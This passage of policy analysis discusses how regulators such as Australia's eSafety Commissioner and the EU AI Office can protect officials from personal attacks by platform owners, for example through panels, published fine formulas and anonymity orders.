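Collective decisions are the most obvious protection, because a company can't easily blame one person for a panel's decision. Australian law gives eSafety's powers to a single commissioner. A member of her staff issued the notice about the stabbing video, but Musk still attacked the commissioner, Inman Grant. In early 2025 an official review of the Act, led by the former consumer regulator Delia Rickard, recommended replacing the single commissioner with a commission of several members.

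Breton's experience suggests that having a panel make decisions would only partly protect individual officials. The European Commission already makes decisions collectively, yet the United States singled him out because he had written to Musk in his own name. A panel protects its members only if they don't campaign on their own, so the rules should also require a second person to approve any public letter about an open case.

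eSafety approached all the main platforms about the same video, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks it was targeting Musk. This equal treatment did not win the case, though. Kennett noted that other platforms had removed the posts but held that this did not settle what the law required of X. The AI Office has made a sensible start on treating rivals equally by sending its first requests to more than 30 companies at once.

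Published penalty criteria would reduce the suspicion that a regulator has raised a developer's fine because its owner insulted the regulator. Suppose the rules set a fine of 1% of turnover for withholding documents, add half for a repeat offence and then take off a third for prompt correction. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine would start at €200 million, rise to €300 million and fall back to €200 million. Anyone could check that calculation, and insults are not a factor in it. The Commission's fine on X can't be checked this way because the decision contains no formula. No court has yet decided whether published criteria would defeat a claim of bias.

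Restraint in public statements takes little effort, but its effect is hard to judge. The Commission kept quiet about Musk's insults in August 2024, but Breton's letter had already done the damage. In Australia, mentions of Inman Grant still averaged 2,585 a day between May and mid-June, even though Musk had stopped actively posting about her. This suggests that restraint helps most before a quarrel starts.

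Regulators can still defend themselves without attacking anyone. When eSafety dropped the video case, it quoted X's own figures showing that the company had deleted 40,000 items worldwide after reports of illegality. That was a fair reply to the charge of global censorship because it addressed X's conduct, not its owner's character.

Separating the investigator from the decider has the best record so far. In Australia, a judge decides on injunctions and civil penalties. The Federal Court refused Commissioner Inman Grant an injunction in 2024, then imposed a penalty on X, with X's agreement, in 2026. Because the court had already ruled against her, X could hardly claim that it was acting on her personal grudge. The European Commission both investigates model providers and decides on their fines, and EU judges become involved only afterwards. The Commission could get part of the benefit of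 separation by having officials from outside the investigation review each draft decision before the company receives it.

None of this protects junior staff from threats. To do that, Kennett imposed a two-year ban on publishing the names of the officials who worked on the notice. The AI Office could ask a court for a similar order. Anonymity would help less outside court, because few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and developers' own researchers have probably met most of them.
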